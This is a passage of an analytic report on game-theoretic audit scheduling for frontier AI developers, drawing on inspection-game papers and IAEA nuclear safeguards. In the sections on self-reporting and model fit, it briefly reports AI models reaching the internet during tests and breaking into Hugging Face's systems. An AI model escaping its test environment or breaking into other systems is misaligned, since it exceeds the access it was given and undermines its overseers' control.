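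Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that practitioners like the idea of using unpredictable inspections to keep a potential violator in permanent uncertainty. In these models, though, random dates help an auditor little if the developer knows when each audit has ended. This result depends on measuring harm by the expected number of days before detection. An auditor who cares about detecting a violation by a deadline may still want random dates, even when the developer sees every audit.

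### Missed violations and false alarms

Now let each interim audit find an existing violation only with detection probability d, while the full audit on 31 December still finds everything. With k audits that the developer can observe, the expected detection time becomes

t0/(1 + k × d).

Frequency and thoroughness matter equally here, as they did in the compliance condition, so four interim audits that each catch half of all violations are as good as two perfect ones. If d is 50% rather than 100%, the time to detection rises from 183 to 243 days with one interim audit, and from 91 to 146 days with three.

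Unreliable audits should also come earlier. If a single interim audit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, its best date moves from early July to 2 May. If the auditor kept to July, a developer that started a violation on 1 January could expect it to go undetected for 274 days, because the audit would miss it half the time and the violation would then last all year. With three such audits, the best dates are about 14 March, 26 May and 7 August. The last gap is twice as long as the others because only the year-end audit is reliable.

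Secret dates lose some of their advantage when audits miss violations. With one interim audit on a secret date, the expected detection time is t0 × e^(−d), which is 221 days when the detection probability d is 50%. The gain over a known date falls from about 48 days with perfect detection to 22. For two audits on secret dates, Avenhaus and Krieger conjecture a formula that gives 158 days at the same detection probability, compared with 183 for known dates.

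They also work through a case in which the inspector can choose between a few thorough visits and many light ones. The goal is an expected detection time of 2.9 months, and the inspector samples from 100 items, three of which the operator has falsified. With four visits a year, the inspector has to check 40 items per visit, or 160 in total. With seven visits, 18 items per visit are enough, or 126 in total. More frequent visits reduce the number of items checked but add travel and preparation. Five visits are cheapest if the fixed cost of a visit is between 8 and 20 times the cost of checking one item. For AI developers the fixed cost is probably high, since evaluators have to learn a company's systems, which favours fewer and deeper audits.

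The assumption that the year-end audit finds everything is generous. If four evenly spaced audits a year, including the year-end one, each had an independent 50% chance of finding a violation, a violation that started just after an audit would last 183 days on average, compared with 146 days in the model. If all the audits tended to miss the same kind of violation, it could last for years.

False alarms have a smaller effect on the best dates. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model of a hidden inspection, a false alarm reveals to the violator that the inspection has taken place, so the violator starts the violation immediately. Their example is a plant that might discharge sewage into a river, but the formula also applies to a developer. If audits never miss a violation, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the expected detection time from 134 days to 137. If an audit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation,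 the same false-alarm rate adds about one day to an expected detection time of 221 days.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, reach a similar conclusion for two interim inspections that the operator can observe. They find that false alarms should move the inspection dates forward, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the expected cost of a false alarm to the profit from a violation. They expect this ratio to be very small and conclude that planners may ignore it, although in their own numerical example it is 0.1, which moves the first inspection forward by about a month. But if a false alarm costs a developer $5 million to clear up and occurs in 10% of audits, and a year-long violation is worth $100 million, the ratio is 0.005 and the first date moves by less than two days. False alarms still weaken deterrence, as in the inspection game, but an auditor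 who is only choosing dates can ignore them.

### Detection within a critical time

If a violation does its harm within a month, the value of auditing depends on the chance that an audit falls in that month, so reducing the expected detection time from 91 days to 55 does not help by itself.

Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus modelled this in 2001 by dividing the period into L blocks, each as long as the critical time. The developer picks one block and starts its violation at the beginning of it. The auditor picks k blocks and audits at the end of each. Both plan in advance, and neither sees what the other has done. The auditor catches the violation in time only if one of the audits is at the end of the block the developer picked.

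Without false alarms, both sides do best by treating all blocks alike. The developer chooses each block with probability 1/L, the auditor covers each with probability k/L, and the chance of detection in time is

d × k/L.

If four audits are randomly assigned to twelve one-month blocks, the chance of detecting a violation in a given block is one in three when audits are perfect, and one in six when each audit has a 50% chance of detecting it. The condition for compliance has the same form as in the inspection game, with k/L, the number of audits divided by the number of blocks, replacing the audit probability.

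Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate the condition with a night watchman in a museum. A shift lasts twelve hours and a theft takes fifteen minutes, so the night has 48 blocks. In their example, a thief who is caught loses three times as much as a successful thief gains, and the watchman always catches a thief who steals during the same block as a round. The watchman then has to make rounds in twelve of the blocks, or one an hour on average, without the thief knowing which ones.

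In this model, the possibility of false alarms means the auditor should visit more often early in the year. A developer that plans to violate late risks being harmed by false alarms while it waits, which makes an early violation more attractive. This effect disappears if false alarms harm the developer just as much after the violation as before it. Avenhaus and Krieger present this as a warning that such results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

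### Twelve audits or four

Whether random audit dates help when there is a critical time depends on the number of audits. For comparison, the illustrative calculation below assumes perfect audits and a critical time of one month.

Twelve fixed monthly audits catch every violation within a month, even if the developer knows all the dates, because no gap between audits is longer than that. If the audits instead come at random with a constant hazard rate, averaging twelve a year, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Some months have two or three audits and others have none. The auditor would need an average of 36 random audits a year to raise that chance to 95%.

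With four audits a year, the comparison reverses, and random dates catch more violations. Four evenly spaced known dates leave gaps of three months, so a developer that starts a violation right after an audit always has time to finish before the next one. Four random audits catch 1 − e^(−1/3) of violations in time, or about 28%. Holding the audits at the ends of four randomly chosen months, as in the model by Canty and colleagues, raises this to 33% because two audits can then never fall in the same month.

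Comparing expected detection times would not show that random audits can take much longer than fixed ones to detect a violation. If random audits have a constant hazard rate and average four a year, the expected detection time is 91 days, whenever the violation starts. Fixed quarterly audits detect every violation within 91 days, while the random ones take more than half a year in about 14% of cases. If the critical time were 100 days, the fixed schedule would catch every violation in time and the random one only two thirds of them.

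Fixed dates are better when the auditor can audit often enough that no gap exceeds the critical time, and random dates are better otherwise. All of these models treat an audit as instantaneous, but even a light audit of an AI developer takes weeks, so monthly coverage would be hard to achieve with ordinary audits. If the critical time is one month, the options are narrow or automated checks, permanent evaluators, or accepting that some violations will go undetected until it is too late.

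### Running out of audits

If the number of audits is fixed and the developer can count them, it can also wait until the auditor has none left.

Dresher analysed this situation in 1962 with nuclear test ban verification in mind, and Höpfinger later generalised the payoffs. In the Dresher-Höpfinger model, the inspector has k inspections for L steps and decides at each step whether to use one. The inspected party sees whether an inspection took place and can violate at most once. An inspection catches a violation only if both occur in the same step.

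The simplest case has two steps and one audit. Suppose the audit is perfect, and a violation is worth $100 million to the developer if it escapes detection and costs it a net $1.4 billion if it doesn't, as with the $1.5 billion fine in the inspection game. If the auditor uses the audit in the first step, the developer can safely violate in the second. The auditor therefore uses it in the first step with a probability of only 1 in 16. At that probability, the developer expects to gain $6.25 million whether it violates immediately or waits and violates only if the audit has been used.

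That gain is small but always positive. However large the fine, a developer that can observe the audits violates with some probability, because there is always a chance the auditor will run out of audits before the end. If the developer can't observe the audits, a large enough fine deters it completely. Observation also helps the developer when there are more steps. With twelve steps, four perfect audits, and a loss from being caught equal to the gain from escaping, the developer expects to gain 33% of that amount if it has to plan in advance and 42% if it can see the audits.

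An auditor can avoid the problem by not fixing the number of audits. In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) compare two games that differ only in whether k is the exact or the expected number of inspections. They conclude that the game with a fixed number has no deterrent effect, and that leaving the number open may cost more.

For the AI developer, this could mean replacing a promise of four audits a year with a monthly lottery that gives a one-in-three chance of an audit. The average is still four a year, and a violation with a critical time of one month still has a one-in-three chance of being detected in time if audits are perfect. But the hazard rate now stays the same all year, so the developer gains nothing by counting audits. The drawback is that the workload is unpredictable. In about one year in fifteen, the auditor would have to do seven or more audits,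 and would need the staff and budget for them.

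## What audit schedule keeps a developer compliant at least cost

Diamond's secret dates shorten the time to detection for a given number of audits. An auditor can also look for the cheapest schedule under which the developer never gains by starting a violation. That schedule has to deter the developer every day of the year, including the day after an audit.

### Ball and Knoepfle's model

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) answers this question for a principal who hires an agent to carry out a long project. Here the principal is the auditor, backed by a regulator's powers, and the agent is the developer. At every moment the developer secretly chooses whether to comply with the safety rules ("work") or not ("shirk").

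The project can end publicly in a breakthrough, which arrives at hazard rate λG while the developer works, or in a breakdown, which arrives at hazard rate λB while it shirks. These rates cover only the breakthroughs and breakdowns that depend on the developer's effort. Those that would happen anyway raise the rate r at which both sides discount the future.

Every audit costs the auditor the same amount, and the auditor commits in advance to a rule for choosing the dates. At first, audits are perfect, so each one reveals whether the developer has ever shirked. If it has, the auditor ends the project and the developer earns nothing more from it.

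Let U0 be the total value the developer gets from shirking until a breakdown if nobody ever audits it, and let U1 be the value it gets from working until a breakthrough. The auditor is needed only if U0 is larger than U1.

Suppose audits come at fixed intervals of length τ. A developer that shirks until the next audit earns U0(1 − e^(−(λB + r)τ)) and then loses the project. Working is at least as good if this amount is no more than U1, so the longest interval that deters shirking satisfies

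e^(−(λB + r)τ) = (U0 − U1)/U0.

Now suppose audits come at random with a constant hazard rate γ. For a shirking developer, an audit is one more event that can end the project, and it reduces the value of shirking from U0 to U0(λB + r)/(λB + r + γ). Setting this equal to U1 gives the lowest hazard rate that deters shirking:

γ = (λB + r)(U0 − U1)/U1.

In one of Ball and Knoepfle's examples, λG + r = 1, λB + r = 2, U0 = 2 and U1 = 5/4. Fixed audits then have to come every 0.49 time units, while random audits, with a hazard rate of 1.2, come every 0.83 time units on average. Over the life of the project, the fixed audits cost as much as 1.58 immediate audits and the random ones as much as 1.20, or about 24% less. The saving is smaller than the drop in frequency because some random audits come early, when discounting has hardly reduced their cost.

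### Why breakdowns favour random dates

An audit planned for next year deters a developer from shirking only if the developer expects to still be in business by then. If shirking makes a breakdown likely, the developer may be gone before the audit, so a distant audit deters much less than an early one. The auditor expects the developer to comply and survive, so the risk of a breakdown does not similarly lower its expected cost of a distant audit.

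This difference makes it worthwhile to randomize the audit date. Let x be the expected discounted cost of an audit planned for a given date, which is 1 for an immediate audit and close to 0 for a very distant one. The loss a shirking developer faces from the audit is proportional to x raised to the power (λB + r)/(λG + r), which is 2 in the example. A single date with x = 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, in units of U0. A coin toss between a date with x = 0.2 and one with x = 0.8 has the same average cost but produces an average loss of 0.34.

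If the power is 1/2 instead, the single date produces a threat of 0.71 and the coin toss only 0.67, so the auditor should use one date. A single date is better when work speeds up breakthroughs by more than it delays breakdowns, because shirking then prolongs the project and a shirking developer can expect to still be there when the auditor arrives.

Ball and Knoepfle prove that the cheapest audit policy that prevents shirking has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an imminent audit stays the same however long the developer has gone without one. This leaves a developer that has complied so far indifferent between working and shirking at every moment. The argument for spreading dates, taken alone, would have the auditor come either almost at once or almost never, so a developer that got through the early period without an audit would realise that it was safe and start to shirk.

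"Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?" concludes that fixed dates suit an entrepreneur or a researcher working toward a discovery, while random dates suit a guard at a nuclear plant or a bank trying to avoid default. If effort raises the rate of discoveries as much as it lowers the rate of failures, the two schedules cost the same.

If the two rates in the example are swapped, so that λG + r = 2 and λB + r = 1, Ball and Knoepfle's formulas imply that fixed audits every 0.95 time units are enough to keep the developer compliant. Random audits with the same effect cost 70% more, even though they come only every 1.67 time units on average. The fixed audits cost less because a compliant developer has usually achieved its breakthrough before the scheduled date, so the audit never takes place.

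### Missing and disappearing evidence

In the general version of the model, shirking leaves evidence at random moments, at rate δ. An audit finds any evidence that exists, so a developer that has shirked for a time s passes with probability e^(−δs). A second audit the day after the first would almost certainly give the same result, so the auditor has a reason to space audits out. This strengthens the case for fixed audit dates when the developer's work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and weakens the case for random dates when the work mainly prevents breakdowns.

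Ball and Knoepfle also give their breakdown example with δ = 5, so shirking leaves its first evidence after 0.2 time units on average. The cheapest policy then starts with a quiet period of 0.36 time units without audits. By their formulas, the auditor should audit at the end of the quiet period with 68% probability. If it doesn't, the next audit comes at a constant hazard rate, after another 0.45 time units on average. Every audit starts a new quiet period.

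This policy is only about 2% cheaper than the best fixed schedule, an audit every 0.46 time units (again calculated from the formulas). A developer that shirked for that whole interval would fail the audit nine times out of ten, so most of the 24% saving disappears even when audits are fairly reliable. Fixed dates are cheapest if δ is below about 3.7, the point at which a developer that shirked from one audit to the next would pass about one time in five. An auditor with a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the figure used in the inspection game, is well within this range. If δ is below 1.2, no schedule deters the developer, because even daily audits would find too little evidence of shirking.

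Random dates regain their advantage if the developer can remove evidence of shirking. Suppose this evidence disappears at rate ρ while the developer works. With fixed dates, the developer could shirk for most of the interval, then work just before the audit to remove the evidence. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that American nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches.

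Ball and Knoepfle prove that random audits with a constant hazard rate are the uniquely cheapest policy if ρ + λG is at least δ + λB. In the example with δ = 5, this requires a ρ of at least 6. The audits have to come every 0.45 time units on average when ρ is 6, and every 0.24 when it is 12. Random audits are therefore the best policy for a developer that cleans up quickly, but they also have to be more frequent.

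### Audits that also inform the regulator

The auditor in Ball and Knoepfle's model uses information only to punish shirking. A regulator might also need to know how safe a developer's systems are, for instance to decide whether hospitals should use them.

The model in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) includes both purposes. A firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at rate λ and redraw the quality, and the firm's effort makes high quality more likely. Each inspection makes the current quality public. The firm earns more when its reputation is better, and there are no fines.

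If incentives are the only concern, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that the chance of an inspection is the same however long ago the last one was. In one of their examples, the discount rate is 0.1, λ is 1, and full effort costs a tenth of the difference in earnings between the best and worst reputations. By their formulas, fixed inspections must come every 1.4 time units to motivate the firm, while random ones can come every 3.2 on average, at less than half the cost.

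With fixed dates, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort just after an inspection, because a shock may well change its quality before the next one. The interval has to be short enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the threat of inspection stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. In Ball and Knoepfle's basic model, by contrast, evidence of past shirking never disappears, and random dates save nothing without breakthroughs and breakdowns. Much of the difference between the two models' results thus depends on whether evidence of a violation can disappear over time.

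If the regulator's only concern is information, fixed intervals are best. Immediately after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn nothing from another. Its uncertainty then grows, quickly at first and more slowly later, until a new inspection is worth the cost. Under a random schedule, the regulator would sometimes inspect when there was almost nothing to learn and sometimes wait too long. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which undergo one kind of check every 400 to 600 flight hours.

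When both purposes matter, the best policy may again be a period without inspections, followed by a possible inspection at its end and then random inspections at a constant hazard rate. A regulator with many firms can run this policy with two lists. Recently inspected firms go on the first list and are exempt from inspection for a fixed time. The regulator then inspects some of them and moves the rest to the second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random, regardless of how long they have been on it. There are too few frontier developers for such lists, but an auditor could keep them for a single developer's sites, models and safety controls.

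Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator then inspects so often to gather information that the firm already has enough reason to make an effort. Random dates work better when inspections are expensive or when effort costs the firm a lot. An automated check of a developer's access logs might therefore run on a fixed timetable, while a weeks-long expert search for deliberate violations might begin on a random date.

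News from outside can also change the schedule. In their model, when bad news is more likely to come out about low-quality firms, its arrival often leads to more frequent inspections. For AI developers, such news might come from a security researcher or a former employee.

### Self-reporting and auditors who might skip an audit

Both models assume the auditor can commit to its audit schedule, but an auditor that expects the developer to comply always has an incentive to skip the next audit and save its cost. Achim and Knoepfle analyze the case where the auditor can't commit, using the model in which a developer that reports a breach pays fines until the breach ends.

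The cheapest arrangement then has regular audits on dates the developer can predict. If an expected audit doesn't happen, the developer notices at once, concludes that the auditor has stopped paying attention, and stops making an effort. This gives the auditor a reason to turn up. With secret random dates, the developer can't tell whether the auditor skipped an audit or none was scheduled. The auditor would follow a random schedule only if it were indifferent between the possible dates, and in that case it could pick one of them in advance at no extra cost.

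Audits stop during a reported breach, which saves the auditor money. The developer pays a one-off fine when it reports the breach, in addition to the continuing fine. The one-off fine grows with the time since the last audit, because otherwise a developer that discovered a breach would keep quiet and hope to repair it before the auditor came.

The inputs in this example are invented, and the results come from Achim and Knoepfle's formulas. Suppose compliance costs a developer $100 million a year and the most it can lose is $2.75 billion. About once a year, something happens that could put it out of compliance, and effort gives it an 80% chance of being compliant afterwards. The discount rate is 10%. Audits must then come every 22 months. The developer pays almost nothing for a breach it reports right after an audit, about $256 million for one it reports halfway to the next audit, and about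 $830 million for one it reports just before that audit. It also pays $192 million a year until the breach ends. If an audit finds a hidden breach, the developer loses the full $2.75 billion.

If the auditor could commit to random dates, one audit every ten years on average would be enough. The developer would pay no one-off fine, only $137.5 million a year while it was in breach. Hiding the breach would save it that amount but create a 10% chance each year of losing a further $1.375 billion, an expected loss equal to the saving.

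The difference between fixed and random audits grows when conditions change faster. If disturbances came every two months instead of every year, fixed audits would have to take place every five and a half months, because a developer in breach could hope that the next disturbance would restore compliance before the audit. Random audits could still be more than eleven years apart on average. Achim and Knoepfle prove that as compliance becomes less persistent, the cost of predictable audits grows without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. Frontier developers change their systems every few weeks, so an auditor who can commit to random dates could greatly reduce the cost of auditing them.

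Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways for an auditor to commit to its schedule. One is to have different bodies plan the audits and carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national supervisor, BaFin, schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the body that chooses the dates doesn't save money by dropping one. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for tens of thousands of facilities a year. With only a few AI developers, skipped audits would be harder to spot in the published results. An auditor could instead deposit its randomly drawn dates with a court or another third party, which would publish them at the end of the year.

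Self-reporting without audits is dangerous. Achim and Knoepfle give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. A congressional investigation blamed the crashes largely on "grossly insufficient oversight".

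Self-reporting also requires the developer to know that it is in breach. In the model, the developer always knows and always reports the truth, so the auditor never learns anything new from the audits. A real developer may not notice a breach. Anthropic, for example, did not notice at first when its AI models reached the internet during tests. The auditor therefore needs some audits to find breaches the developer has missed, and Varas and colleagues' argument for regular dates applies to those audits.

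### How well the models fit AI developers

Much safety work at AI developers, such as protecting model weights from theft and monitoring internal agents, resembles the guard's job. It mainly prevents bad events, which favours auditing on random dates. Other commitments are closer to research. If a developer has promised to find a reliable way to detect deception in its models, the work is meant to produce a breakthrough, and Ball and Knoepfle's result favours checking progress on fixed dates.

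In the theoretical model, a breakdown ends the project and the developer's income from it. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stayed in business and kept releasing models. If most accidents are like that, λB is small even when shirking causes many of them, and random audit dates save little.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the size of λB matters. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year if it complies and $1.5 billion if it violates, with a discount rate of 10%. Violating adds a 2% chance a year of a disaster that ends the business, and complying adds none. If audits are perfect and a failed audit closes the company, the developer will comply when audited every 13 years on a fixed schedule or every 33 years on average at random, and the random audits are 15% cheaper. If violating carries no risk of disaster, the intervals shrink to 11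 and 20 years, and the two schedules cost the same. Audits have to be more frequent in this second case because the risk of disaster no longer deters the developer from violating.

Competition between developers may strengthen the case for random audit dates. In the model, work brings the breakthrough closer, but an AI developer might finish sooner by skipping safety tests. If the developer benefits from this violation at release and the auditor can do little afterwards, the violation shortens the period in which an audit matters, just as a breakdown does. Ball and Knoepfle don't discuss this case, but their mathematics covers it, because one-off gains and losses can be spread over the developer's income without changing the results.

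Whether a violation leaves lasting evidence depends on the rule. A secret training run leaves traces in computing records, electricity bills and the memories of dozens of employees. If someone switches off a safeguard for a few days, the only trace may be a line in a log, which the developer may be able to delete. Surprise audits are most useful against violations whose evidence is easy to erase. Requiring tamper-proof logs would partly substitute for surprise, because developers could no longer delete the evidence before a scheduled audit.

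The calculation above assumes that a failed audit ends the project, and this is the assumption that fits frontier AI worst. Audits can be decades apart in that calculation because a single failure destroys a business worth $10 billion. If the regulator would instead close the company after only 5% of failed audits, and otherwise let it start afresh without a penalty, random audits would have to come every 20 months on average to have the same effect. If the chance of closure were 1%, the developer would need three audits a year. Doubts about whether the regulator would close the company can therefore change the right audit frequency far more than the choice between fixed and random dates does.

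The same doubts apply to the result in *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), where the principal chooses what evidence to look for as well as how often to look. When the agent has to work throughout, the principal does best to look for rare but strong signs of shirking and end the relationship as soon as one appears. Monitoring becomes less frequent and more precise over time, because an agent that has lasted longer has more to lose from termination. For a successful AI developer, this would mean fewer and deeper audits as the company grows. But a regulator may also find a larger company harder to shut down, which would make the threat of termination that justifies longer gaps between audits less credible.

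## How nuclear inspectors set detection times and probabilities

The models so far take the critical time and the detection probability as given. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has had to choose figures for both and defend them to the governments it inspects. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

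The standard agreement between the IAEA and a state provides for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. The agreement doesn't define "timely" or "significant". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an expert advisory group recommended figures in 1977 after several years of work. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA later put them into its glossary.

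### From a bomb to an inspection schedule

The IAEA starts with the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture.

The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested all the other parts. It doesn't include the time for moving the material or assembling the bomb.

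The IAEA uses the conversion time to set a timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. This goal determines how often they visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
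| Unused compounds of either, including fresh plutonium fuel | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The goals appear in the 2001 edition, and the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) repeats them. The IAEA allows longer goals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

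Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, in which less than 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. A state would have to enrich this fuel further before it could make a bomb, so inspectors can visit a store of fresh reactor fuel once a year, while a store of separated plutonium needs monthly checks.

### How many items to check

An inspector who visits on time can still miss a diversion by looking at the wrong containers. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and uses the higher values for material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon.

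Suppose a store has N containers, and a state would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity. It leaves dummies in their place. If the inspector picks n containers at random, the chance of missing all the dummies is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the highest acceptable chance of missing them, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

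For example, a store might have 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so a state that wants 8 kg has to empty four. For a 90% detection probability, β is 0.1, the fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, and n is 43.8, so the inspector has to check 44 containers. An exact count of the possible samples gives a detection probability of 90.6%. A 50% probability would take 16 checks, and a 20% probability would take six.

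An inspector has to check many more containers in a larger store, because the number of dummies depends on how much material a bomb needs, whatever the store's size. If there were 1,000 such containers, the state would still need to empty only four, and the inspector would have to check 438.

The state could also take a little from many containers. If it removed a tenth of the plutonium from 40 of the 100, a random sample of six would include at least one of those 40 with about 96% probability. But the inspector would need an instrument precise enough to detect that 0.2 kg was missing. The glossary therefore distinguishes the probability of selecting an item with material missing from the probability of recognising that it is missing. Inspectors accordingly divide their samples between quick, crude measurements and slow, precise ones.

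Measurement errors also cause false alarms. The 2001 glossary gives 5% as the usual upper limit for the false-alarm probability, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as a typical value.

Inspectors can't count powders and liquids, so at plants that process them, they compare the amount of material that should be present with the amount they measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out, minus the closing stock. It is almost never exactly zero. The glossary gives an expected standard error of about 1% for a plant that reprocesses plutonium, so if 800 kg passes through in a year, the error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Cochran argues that at a plant ten times as large, a state could divert a significant quantity about every month without the diversion being detectable from the accounts.

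### Yearly, interim and surprise inspections

Facility operators usually take a full inventory once a year, and inspectors verify it at the time or soon afterwards. The IAEA can then tell whether a significant quantity has gone missing since the last inventory, even if someone removed it little by little. Inspectors also carry out interim inspections between the yearly ones to look for a sudden diversion.

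Interim inspections can be short because inspectors leave seals and cameras behind. If the seal on a container is intact, they don't have to measure its contents again. In 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals, according to the IAEA.

Operators normally get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at others. The standard agreement also lets inspectors carry out some routine inspections without notice. At the end of 2013, 50 facilities in 23 states had arrangements for unannounced inspections, and 46 facilities in 13 states had arrangements for short-notice inspections.

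The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for factories that make reactor fuel. These factories ship fuel throughout the year, so much of it leaves before an inspector sees it. A state could also lend material from one facility to another so that inspectors count it twice. Under the scheme, the operator regularly sends to a "mailbox" an electronic declaration of what it has made and moved. Each declaration has a time stamp, and the operator can't take it back. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the declarations with what is in the factory. Since the operator has to declare everything before it knows whether anyone will check, a few visits can cover the whole year's production.

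Surprise inspections are also useful at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Operators don't want outsiders to study the centrifuges, so inspectors enter the halls only occasionally, but they can do so at short notice. Without short-notice visits, an operator might produce weapons-grade uranium between scheduled inspections. According to Cochran, inspectors have become much better at detecting this since the mid-1990s, when they began collecting dust from surfaces. The dust contains uranium particles that are very hard to clean up, so the exact date of a visit matters less.

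Avenhaus and Krieger studied how many unannounced interim inspections to hold at European fuel factories and at spent-fuel stores at power plants. The IAEA was replacing some of its scheduled interim inspections in the European Union with a smaller number of unannounced ones, while Euratom, the EU's inspectorate, continued its regular visits.

Official documents left so much unspecified that Avenhaus and Krieger first had to list the possible assumptions, such as whether the operator waits to see when the inspectors come and whether the inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time. The combinations gave 36 models, and they analysed four in detail. They left out the case where inspectors decide during the year when to come next, because inspectorates would find this hard to organise.

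An inspectorate can use these results to calculate the expected detection time from the number of visits and the chance of missing a violation, or to work out what it would take to achieve a chosen detection time.

### From single facilities to whole states

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared facilities. A better sampling plan for those facilities would not have revealed it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) write that the most significant changes to the safeguards system came after 1991, and that they changed the philosophy of verification as well as the inspectors' work.

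An additional protocol, introduced in 1997, gives the IAEA more information and access to more places in states that accept it. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret activity in one of these states, it can reduce routine inspections at some facilities. The IAEA calls this arrangement integrated safeguards, and 69 states had it at the end of 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

The older rules, known as the Safeguards Criteria, prescribed how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. Under them, the IAEA assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, whatever was known about its industry. The IAEA now writes a plan for each state as a whole. Its analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could acquire material for a weapon, then choose inspections that could detect the steps in each. They don't try to judge whether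 the state intends to use any of them.

One path in the 2014 document has four steps. A state diverts uranium from a declared plant, secretly makes it into targets, irradiates them in a declared research reactor, and separates the plutonium in a secret facility. As an illustration, if inspectors had a 20% chance of detecting each step, independently of the others, they would have a 59% chance of detecting at least one.

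Inspection effort can also change as a state's capabilities change. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) reproduces the IAEA's figures for enrichment plants in states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force, a group that included Iran. Inspections at these plants rose from 73 in 2010 to 249 in 2015. An interim nuclear deal gave inspectors daily access to Iran's enrichment plants in 2014 and 2015, which probably explains most of the increase.

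### The dispute over timeliness goals

Cochran's main objection is that the table of goals gives the IAEA more time to detect a diversion of plutonium metal than a state would need to turn the metal into bomb parts. The conversion could take 7 to 10 days, but the IAEA aims to detect the diversion within a month. If inspections came every 30 days on known dates, a state that started right after one could have the parts 20 days before the next. Cochran considers the conversion time realistic, calculating that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945.

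For the other materials, the goal is at least as long as the upper end of the estimated conversion time. Cochran also thinks that even a detection time as short as the conversion time would leave too little time to respond, because IAEA staff would have to report to the agency's board, the board would have to report to the UN Security Council, and governments would then have to put pressure on the state.

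He also cites earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. Inspections would then take much more work. In the store with 2 kg containers, a single container would hold more than enough for a bomb under that threshold, and the inspector would have to check 90 of the 100 containers instead of 44.

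Secret facilities appear on no inspection schedule and can also shorten the conversion time. Cochran describes an Oak Ridge study that concluded a state could build a simple reprocessing plant in four to six months and have its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting it. A centrifuge plant that makes enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year would take up about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of electricity.

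The IAEA justifies its goals partly by deterrence. A state that diverts plutonium risks exposure even if it finishes the bomb parts first, and it may then face sanctions or an attack. The IAEA calls the strength of this deterrent "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to grow as detection improves. Inspections also assure other states that a country is keeping its promises. The IAEA claims only to make this assurance credible, since absolute assurance is impossible. The conversion times assume that a state has completed all its other preparations undetected, but the plans for whole states give inspectors a chance to notice those preparations first.

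The other consideration is cost. The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field, and they have more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover. According to Heinonen, 58 of the facilities the IAEA evaluated in 2000 had unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Visiting each of these monthly would take about 700 visits a year, and visiting them weekly would take about 3,000. In 2010 the IAEA made about 1,900 inspections in all states with comprehensive agreements. Those agreements also require it to keep the number and intensity of its inspections to the minimum it needs. Remote monitoring is cheaper, and by the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities.

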